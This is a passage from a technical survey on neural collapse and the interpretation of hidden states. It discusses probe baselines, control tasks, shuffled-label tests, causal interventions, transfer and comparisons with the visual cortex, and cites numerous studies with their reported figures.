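A real network computes its hidden states from images, so the theorem is a good approximation only if the network is flexible enough to memorise its training data. To test this, Zhu and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR10 with a random one and trained four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet18 networks of several widths. Networks that were wide enough reached zero training error, and their hidden states collapsed. Narrower networks made more errors and collapsed less. Each "class" was an arbitrary mixture of aeroplanes, frogs, lorries and the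 other kinds of image in the dataset, so collapse toward training labels does not show that the categories are meaningful.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) also reports that the labels determine the final clusters. After training accuracy reached 100%, the hidden states formed 5 or 20 clusters, depending on the labels provided.

Collapse on training data is also a poor guide to performance on new data, as *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* concludes from the results with random labels. Zhu and colleagues found the same with correct labels. Three optimizers all produced collapse on MNIST and CIFAR10, but the networks differed noticeably in test accuracy.

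Held-out data can expose memorised labels. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets, after randomly corrupting between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels. They measured memorisation by how far the corrupted training examples lay from the mean of the test examples in their class. As memorisation increased, test images of the same class spread further apart. With cross-entropy loss, the square root of NC1 on the test images rose roughly linearly with memorisation until memorisation became severe.

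Collapse and good generalization can still occur together. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, analysed a three-layer network and took the data into account. They proved that training can achieve both NC1 and a test loss close to zero if the classes are well separated in the data.

A category can be meaningless even when hidden states collapse on held-out data. Suppose someone puts aeroplanes, frogs and lorries in one class and all other objects in a second. A network could learn this rule and apply it to new photographs, so the hidden states for those photographs could collapse too, although no ordinary word describes either class. Held-out collapse shows that the network can predict the category from the input, but people have to judge whether the category means anything.

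### Baselines for probe accuracy

The simplest baseline is always guessing the most common category. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) accounts for it by using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the two categories so that chance is 50%.

The next comparison is the same probe on an untrained network of the same architecture. Random weights can preserve much of the input. Suppose an untrained layer computes $h=Rx$, where $R$ is a random square matrix. $R$ almost certainly has an inverse, so for any linear probe with weights $a$ on the input, there is a probe on the hidden states with the same scores:

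$$\langle a,x\rangle=\langle (R^{-1})^\top a,\;h\rangle.$$

If the category is linearly readable in the input, it is equally readable after this layer. Only the gap between the trained and untrained networks can be due to training. It also helps to include a classifier that sees only the input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* includes one that receives only short sequences of characters from the text.

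A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe could recognise individual words and memorise their usual tags. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. They called this a control task. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

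$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on parts of speech, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units could have done so largely by memorising. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. The best layer can also depend on whether probes are judged by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

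An ordinary shuffle gives every example its own random label, which should bring held-out accuracy down to chance. A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so memorising words from the training set helps on the test set, where they recur. Driving data have a similar problem if excerpts from one recording appear in both the training and test sets. The matching control task would give all excerpts from a recording the same random label.

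Another solution is to prevent the overlap. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses control tasks to test linear probes on two Pythia language models. For some tasks, the training and test sets share no word sequences, so memorising sequences cannot raise the test score.

Selectivity depends on the geometry of the hidden states as well as on the probe. For example, two verbs, "eat" and "sing", and two nouns, "cup" and "tree", might each have one hidden state. Besides verbs against nouns, the words can be split into equal halves in two other ways, which can serve as control tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear probe.

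| Placement of the hidden states | Verbs vs nouns | Control tasks | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, one for each part of speech | 100% | 50% and 50% | 50 |
| Four corners of a square | 100% | 100% and 75% | 12.5 |
| Four corners of a regular tetrahedron | 100% | 100% and 100% | 0 |

Probe accuracy for parts of speech is perfect in every row, but only the first placement has collapsed toward them. The tetrahedron is symmetric across all three splits. A selectivity of zero therefore doesn't mean the information is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that low probe accuracy is also weak evidence that information is missing, because it shows only that a linear probe cannot read the category at that layer.

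### Shuffled labels for collapse measures

Measures of collapse also need a comparison with chance. A researcher can shuffle the category labels among the examples, recompute the CDNV and repeat this many times. If the CDNV for the real labels lies within the range of values from the shuffled labels, there is no evidence of clustering.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, combined neural-collapse measurements with a shuffled-label comparison. They trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and tracked NC1, the lengths and angles of the class means, and errors under the nearest-class-center rule. They also grouped images by how small changes in a layer would affect the network's output. At the end of training, the last hidden layer of a ReLU network gave 11 groups with a purity of 0.999, meaning that 99.9% of the images showed the most common digit in their group. When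 they shuffled the digit labels and kept the group sizes the same, purity fell to about 0.11.

Purity can be misleading when groups are small, because a group with one image is always pure. Lanzillotta and Hofmann therefore also reported how many images were in groups of one. Their shuffling comparison rules out chance as the reason the groups match the digits. However, the digits were the training labels, and the shuffling tested the groups, not NC1. Lanzillotta and Hofmann also note that collapse of the hidden states and grouping by digit can develop together without either causing the other.

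### Categories that occur together

Shuffling the labels cannot reveal that a probe relies on a different feature correlated with the named one. Suppose a network encodes speed but not the type of road user, and a researcher tests it on 100 pedestrians, 95 of them slow, and 100 vehicles, 20 of them slow. A probe that labels everything slow as a pedestrian gets 95 pedestrians and 80 vehicles right, for an accuracy of 87.5%. With shuffled labels it would score about 50%, so the result looks convincing.

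The researcher can find out what the probe detects by testing it on slow road users only. It classifies all 115 of them as pedestrians. Its accuracy is still 83%, because most of them are pedestrians, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. A matched subset therefore needs either equal numbers from each category or balanced accuracy as the measure. The speeds also have to match closely. If "slow" covers everything up to 25 km/h, the vehicles in the subset may still be faster on average than the pedestrians. Pairing each pedestrian with a vehicle at nearly the same speed avoids this.

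If the old probe fails on the matched examples but a new probe trained on them succeeds on held-out matched examples, the network encodes the type of road user, but the old probe relied on speed. Recomputing the CDNV on the matched examples can also show whether the class means still differ.

Correlated features can explain why a probe fails on data from a new source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict how well the writer of a text knows a foreign language. The probes' agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 on texts from the same collections as the training data and 0.379 on texts from other collections. The paper attributes the drop to the probes relying on the language and topic of the texts.

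*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a way to build matching into the examples. Its probe has to distinguish the moral content of two sentences that share a morally loaded verb and differ only in words that have little moral meaning on their own. A classifier based on single words scored 0.63, while the probe scored 0.85 on types of sentence left out of its training. The probe must therefore have used more than individual words. The paper also recommends training the probe without any sentences that contain a particular word, such as "betray", then testing it on those sentences and on paraphrases.

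Matching only controls for the features that a researcher has thought of. Tests on data from several sources can reveal others.

### Readable but unused

A probe can read a feature that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a network encodes a car's speed and its colour along perpendicular directions, and the final layer uses only the direction for speed. Colour is then perfectly readable, but changing it does not affect the output.

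To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the hidden states and watch the output. One method is to erase a direction. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 along which the categories differ. The modified hidden state

$$h'=h-\langle u,\;h-\mu_G\rangle\,u$$

has the same value along $u$ for every example, and is unchanged in all other directions. Another method is to shift the hidden states along $u$, as Taş and Wagner did to speed up and slow down traffic forecasts. If the output changes in the way the category's name suggests, and changes much less for random directions and shifts of the same size, this is good evidence that the network uses the feature.

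Erasing one direction may not remove a category. In the earlier example, category A was at (1, 6) and (1, −4), category B was at (−1, 4) and (−1, −6), and the linear probe used only the first coordinate. Erasing that coordinate leaves 6 and −4 for A and 4 and −6 for B. A new probe that assigns values above 5 to A and all others to B still gets three of the four right. Erasing the line between the class means works better here, because both categories then have the same two hidden states. A new probe should therefore always be trained after the erasure. If it still succeeds, an unchanged output does not show that the network ignores the category. It is also possible to conclude wrongly from a changed output that the network uses the category, since erasing a direction can damage other features that share it.

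Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count up to ten objects. They found a clear gap between the information that can be read from its hidden states and the information it uses. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a hidden state for each patch and for a classification token, from which it produces its answer. They trained linear probes to predict the count from these hidden states. They also used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one image's computation into another's, to see whether the answer changed.

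| Hidden state | Layers | Count readable by a probe | Copying it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | middle | weakly | yes |
| Patch with an object | final | above 90% | no |
| Classification token | middle | about 90% | no |
| Classification token | final | above 90% | yes |

In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count, but copying the state of a single object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy would have missed this effect. At the end of the network, the result for object patches follows from the architecture, because those patches can no longer affect the classification token. The other results are harder to explain. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing new information into the classification token, but call this interpretation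 preliminary. Copying one patch at a time could also miss information stored in several patches at once.

The gap between what is readable and what affects the output also occurs in language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a word's broader category is linearly readable in four models, and whether changing the corresponding directions changes the predicted words. In Qwen3 14B, the categories were often reasonably readable, but the directions had little effect on the predictions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe reached 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, which processes text and images. However, the effect of an intervention on the output varied by layer and was largest at layer 5.

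Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements after being instructed to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's hidden states into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

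Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changes did not come from a general breakdown. But the first group had an advantage, because Tiwari and colleagues selected it partly for its influence on the answer. The difference also shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The comparison shows that a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor guide to its effect on the model. It does not show that the probe's direction as a whole is unused, since they chose a direction already known to affect the answers.

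### Clusters do not explain the computation

Even if the hidden states cluster by a meaningful category and the network uses that category, we cannot tell from the clusters how the network computes it. A network trained on random labels must memorise each image, yet its last hidden layer can have the same geometry as that of a network trained on correct labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the weight matrices of the inner layers have a much lower effective rank when the labels are correct, meaning that a few directions dominate them. Measuring collapse in the last layer would not detect this difference, which the paper suggests may come from the shared structure of real classes.

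In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) separate the geometry from the explanation. They take neural collapse as the goal and ask which computation would achieve it. They then build a network whose initial weights implement a known algorithm, so its steps are understood before training begins.

They classify images of textures, such as surface materials. They assume that a texture has the same statistical properties everywhere, so a single image is enough to estimate those properties. Their algorithm, the scattering transform, applies filters that respond to local patterns of different sizes and orientations. It takes the magnitude of each response, may filter the result again, and averages over the image. If these averages differ between classes, images of the same texture end up close together for a reason people can state.

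Ordinary training could turn these weights into something with no clear relation to the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit how far the weights may move from their initial values $\Theta_0$:

$$\|\Theta-\Theta_0\|_2\le R.$$

They also prove, under a stability condition, a bound on the gap between training and test error that is proportional to $R$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. A small $R$ therefore helps preserve the interpretation and limit overfitting. But the interpretation of the trained network is only approximate, because even a small change in the weights can matter. The method also requires knowing a suitable algorithm in advance. Textures suit it well because simple averages distinguish them, but no comparable algorithm is available for a category such as "harmful request".

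### What to report

- Whether the network was trained on the categories, and all scores on held-out data.
- The accuracy for each category, balanced accuracy, and the accuracy of always guessing the most common category.
- The same measures for an untrained network of the same architecture, and the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the input.
- The range of CDNV and NCC accuracy over many shuffles of the labels.
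- The probe's accuracy on a control task, its selectivity, and whether words, recordings or scenes appear in both the training and the test set.
- The features most likely to be correlated with each category, with balanced accuracy and the number of examples in each matched subset.
- For any claim that the network uses a category, the effect on the output of erasing or shifting its direction, the effect of equally large random changes, and the accuracy of a new probe trained after the erasure.
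- For any claim about how the network computes a category, evidence from the weights or from interventions on the earlier layers.

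## What strong collapse adds to a representation and what it removes

Full collapse reduces a classifier's decision to finding the nearest class mean, but it leaves nothing in the last hidden layer except the class. If every hidden state equals one of ten class means, each state carries at most $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits, even if it has 2,048 coordinates. Although collapse makes it easier to identify the class the network chose, it therefore also makes it harder to tell what in the photograph led to that choice.

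### Agreement between separately trained networks

An interpretation of one network is more useful if it carries over to others trained on the same task. Two networks will rarely have identical hidden states, because the order and scale of the coordinates are arbitrary. A weaker requirement, called linear identifiability, is that an invertible matrix $M$ converts the hidden states of one network into those of the other:

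$$h_1(x)=M\,h_2(x).$$

Every linear probe for one network then has an equivalent for the other.

Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning*, tested whether collapse brings networks closer to this ideal. They trained pairs of ResNet50 networks independently, with a loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. They compared each pair using canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of coordinates in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across images, then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. They averaged the 10 leading correlations for CIFAR-10 and the 100 leading ones for CIFAR-100, matching the number of classes in each dataset.

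On both datasets, the average rose and the correlations became more uniform after training accuracy had levelled off at around 98%, the point where Wang and Palmer say collapse starts. They saw no significant improvement before then. The hidden states had also become easy to compress. When Wang and Palmer kept only the 10 dimensions of one network that best preserved the information it shared with the other, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.9% to 93.8%. With 100 dimensions on CIFAR-100, it fell from 75.9% to 73.5%.

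Some of this agreement follows from the geometry alone. Suppose two networks collapse completely on three classes. In each network, the three class means form a triangle, and once the means are centred, a linear map can turn either triangle into the other. The same is true for any number of classes, with a simplex in place of the triangle. The networks would match perfectly even if one recognised cats by their ears and the other by their fur. A close match after collapse therefore confirms that both networks learned the same labels, but not that they use the same features.

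Networks can also agree without collapsing. Wang and Palmer found no collapse on ImageNet32, which has 1,000 classes, yet their two networks classified almost exactly the same images correctly. Their test accuracies were 56.8% and 56.5%, and both were right on 56.4% of the images. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 75.7% and 76.0%, but both networks were right on only 69.2% of the images.

### Explanations that point to typical parts

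Prototype networks are image classifiers designed to explain their decisions the way a person can explain identifying a bird, by pointing to its crest, beak and wings.

1. A convolutional network computes a hidden state for each region of the image.
2. The classifier compares these hidden states with stored vectors called prototypes, several for each class, and keeps the best match for each prototype.
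3. A linear layer combines the matches into a score for each class.

In the standard design, training also moves each prototype onto the hidden state of a patch from a real training image, so that people can see what the prototype stands for. The explanation fails if the prototypes of a class converge, because they then all give the same evidence, as when ten prototypes all match the head.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute this failure to neural collapse. They argue that cross-entropy training pushes the hidden states of all regions toward the class mean, so every prototype of the class ends up there too. Earlier methods added a penalty for similar prototypes, which a strong enough pull from the main loss can override. Jia and colleagues instead require the K prototypes of a class to have length 1 and to be at right angles to each other:

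$$U_c^\top U_c = I_K,$$

where the columns of $U_c$ are the prototypes. The set of all matrices that satisfy this condition is called the Stiefel manifold. After each training step, the algorithm returns $U_c$ to this set, so two prototypes can never coincide. The score for class c is

$$z_c=\sum_{k}\sigma_{c,k}\,\max_r\,(u_{c,k}^\top f_r)^2,$$

where $f_r$ is the hidden state of region r and $u_{c,k}$ is the k-th prototype. The weights $\sigma_{c,k}$ cannot be negative, and a penalty sets unneeded ones to zero. Two more penalties encourage each prototype to respond to a small area and different prototypes to respond to different areas.

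Jia and colleagues tested their method, AMP, on 200 bird species and 196 car models. The table compares it with ProtoPNet, the original prototype network, and with a version of AMP without the right-angle constraint. Consistency measures whether a prototype points to the same part in different images. The deletion score measures how much confidence remains as the most important regions are removed, so lower is better.

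| Measure | ProtoPNet | AMP without the constraint | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: accuracy | 84.0% | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| Birds: consistency | 56.0 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| Birds: deletion score | 6.20 | 4.95 | 3.45 |
| Cars: accuracy | 88.7% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Cars: consistency | 26.5 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Cars: deletion score | 8.70 | 6.95 | 5.65 |

The best classifier without built-in explanations was only slightly more accurate, at 89.2% for birds and 93.6% for cars. In a study with 50 participants, AMP's explanations also received better ratings than ProtoPNet's for showing distinct parts and leaving out irrelevant ones.

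These results support the remedy better than the diagnosis, because Jia and colleagues report no measure of neural collapse. Their argument also requires the hidden states of separate regions to converge, but the 2020 experiments measured one hidden state for each whole image. Suppose a bird's head always produces (1, 0) and its wing (0, 1), and the last hidden layer averages them to (0.5, 0.5). The last layer has collapsed completely, but the head and wing are still distinct in the layer before it.

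If all regions had the same hidden state, the constraint could not solve the problem, because each prototype would respond equally to every region and could not distinguish one part from another. AMP's success suggests that the regions' hidden states still differed, although its extra penalties may have helped to keep them distinct.

### Detail that survives collapse

Real networks only approach full collapse, and the small variation that remains can hold a lot of information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five pair labels and confirmed that its hidden states had collapsed toward five points. They then tried to recover the ten original classes without using the original labels.

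1. Take the last-layer hidden states of the training images and separate them by pair.
2. Reduce each pair's hidden states to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. Split the points for each pair into two clusters.
4. Train a linear probe on the full hidden states, using the ten clusters as labels.
5. Test the probe on the original ten-class test set. Because the clusters have no names, try each way of matching them to the classes and keep the best result.

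The probe was more than 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the hidden states had contained only the pair labels, the probe could have reached about 50% at most. The original classes were still visibly separate after 1,000 epochs of training.

Collapse measures can miss this structure because they compare the spread within a class to the distance between classes. Suppose each hidden state is a single number. Aeroplanes lie around 101 and dogs around 99, while cars lie around −99 and frogs around −101, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance within each pair is 1.01, and the means of the two pairs are 200 apart, so the CDNV for the pairs is

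$$\frac{1.01+1.01}{2\cdot 200^2}\approx 0.000025.$$

A threshold at 100 still separates aeroplanes and dogs almost perfectly, even though the near-zero CDNV for the pairs looks like complete collapse. The means for aeroplanes and dogs are 20 standard deviations apart, and the CDNV between these two classes is 0.0025. Moving the two pairs farther apart would bring the CDNV for the pairs even closer to zero without making aeroplanes and dogs any harder to separate.

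The detail may therefore remain even when the score is near zero, but the final layer probably makes little use of it, since that layer gives aeroplanes and dogs almost the same scores. Looking for any remaining detail can help show what the network could tell apart, but that detail explains little about the network's choice among the five labels.

How much detail survives depends on the categories. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things. In the hidden states, bicycles were mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but buses and trains were separate from the bicycles and motorcycles. When they grouped the 100 classes at random, the original classes were much easier to distinguish. Training on natural categories may therefore erase the finer distinctions within them more thoroughly than the result for aeroplanes and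 dogs suggests.

How much detail survives also depends on the architecture and training settings. On the paired classes, the original classes remained separate in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and some learning rates and strengths of weight decay preserved more detail than others. Yang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can keep two groups with the same label apart. The proof covers a limited number of training steps on artificial data, so it does not show that the separation would survive unlimited training.

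### Collapse on new data

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran define collapse separately for training data and new data. Their three definitions all describe what happens as the number of training steps grows without limit.

- Train collapse: the hidden state of every training example converges to the point for its class.
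- Weak test collapse: the hidden state of every new example converges to one of C points, but not necessarily the one for its own class.
- Strong test collapse: the hidden state of every new example converges to the point for its most probable class.

Both kinds of test collapse must occur for training sets of every size. Strong test collapse is therefore unrealistic, because a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify new ones as well as any classifier could.

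Hui and colleagues describe an easy way to produce weak test collapse. Layers added to a trained classifier convert its decision into a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. The new last hidden layer has only C possible states, even for new images, but the classifier makes the same decisions as before. The added layers do not make the rest of the network any easier to understand, so perfect collapse in the last layer is not enough for interpretability.

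Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps, until the training loss was close to zero. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance did not become negligible on test data in any experiment. Even on training data, it sometimes stayed well above zero, for example in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

Collapse on training data and on test data can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000, the ratio fell on test images but rose on training images. They note that they trained for a finite time and would expect the ratio on training images to reach zero for every training set size if training continued forever.

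### Transfer to other categories

Full collapse toward broad categories erases narrower ones, which sharply limits transfer. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and collapses completely. Any classifier that uses its hidden states can then give only two answers, so it can be right for at most two of the ten classes, or 20% of the images.

To test whether partial collapse also does harm, Hui and colleagues trained networks to distinguish odd from even digits in MNIST and animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They saved copies of each network during this training, then trained each copy further to distinguish individual digits or eight kinds of animal and vehicle. Copies with stronger collapse on the original training data reached lower accuracy on the new task. The difference in training time limits this evidence, because the more collapsed copies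 had usually trained for longer, and other effects of long training could also have made them harder to retrain.

These results are compatible with the recovery of ten classes from five pairs. Yang and colleagues mostly merged dissimilar classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs, while Hui and colleagues merged birds, cats, frogs and horses. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that networks are more likely to mix similar classes.

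Galanti and colleagues had reached a more favourable view of collapse two months earlier. They trained classifiers on 5 to 60 classes and tested the hidden states on tasks with five new classes, where guessing would be 20% accurate. With five labelled examples of each new class, their best version was 74.7% accurate on Mini-ImageNet and 82.9% on CIFAR-FS, a dataset made from CIFAR-100. The CDNV fell during training, both on new images of the original classes and on the new classes.

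Hui and colleagues reply that this is not test collapse by their definition. The two groups also measured different things. In the experiments by Galanti and colleagues, training on more classes made the task harder and so weakened collapse on the training data, but it strengthened clustering by new classes not used in training and raised accuracy on them. Clustering by the new classes is therefore a good sign of transfer, unlike strong collapse toward the training labels.

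*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) found a benefit of collapse that may partly offset its drawback. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the hidden states to recognise the new classes. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

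Harun and colleagues designed networks with an encoder followed by a projector. They discouraged collapse in the encoder by penalising hidden states that lie too close to their nearest neighbour. To encourage collapse in the projector, they fixed the weights of its two layers in the form of a simplex ETF. The table compares both parts with ordinary networks. Lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

| Network | Layer | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
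|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet18 | encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet18 | projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
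| ViT-Tiny | projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In all three new networks, the more collapsed projector detected unfamiliar images better than the encoder, but the encoder was better for transfer. Detecting unfamiliar images matters for interpretation because the nearest class mean is little help in understanding an image that belongs to none of the classes.

However, NC1 does not predict detection well across networks. The ordinary VGG17 had collapsed more than the new encoder but was worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Apart from its degree of collapse, the projector also differs from the encoder in having fixed weights and rescaling its outputs to equal length, which could account for some of the contrast between them.

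A representation may transfer well after losing only some of its variation. Luthra and colleagues found that training without labels mainly shrinks the variance along the lines between class means. They also tested how well existing image models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, could separate two randomly chosen classes given a few labelled examples. Their error bound, which depends mainly on the directional CDNV, followed the measured error closely. With a moderate number of examples, the bound fell below the 50% error expected from guessing. Such models can distinguish the classes while keeping other information that an explanation might need.

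### Evidence from visual cortex

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) rejects full collapse as a description of either trained networks or the brain. It reviews work on object manifolds, the sets of responses to different images of the same object. In networks trained on ImageNet, these sets become smaller and easier to separate in deeper layers, but they do not shrink to points. The same is true in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of object recognition in the primate brain.

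The review also gives a reason why some variation may be useful. According to its theory of learning from a few examples, a given amount of variation does less harm when it is spread over many dimensions, because less of it lies along the line between two class means. Recordings from primates show that the number of dimensions falls from early visual areas to an intermediate area called V4, then rises again in IT cortex. In artificial networks, the number of dimensions rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones.

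Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky reject neural collapse in a single sentence, citing two earlier studies and the work of Hui and colleagues. Their conclusion agrees with the 2020 measurements on ImageNet and does not contradict the near-complete collapse on small datasets such as MNIST. The theorems about neural collapse do not imply that it occurs in the brain, since they apply to networks that minimise a particular loss on a fixed set of labels.
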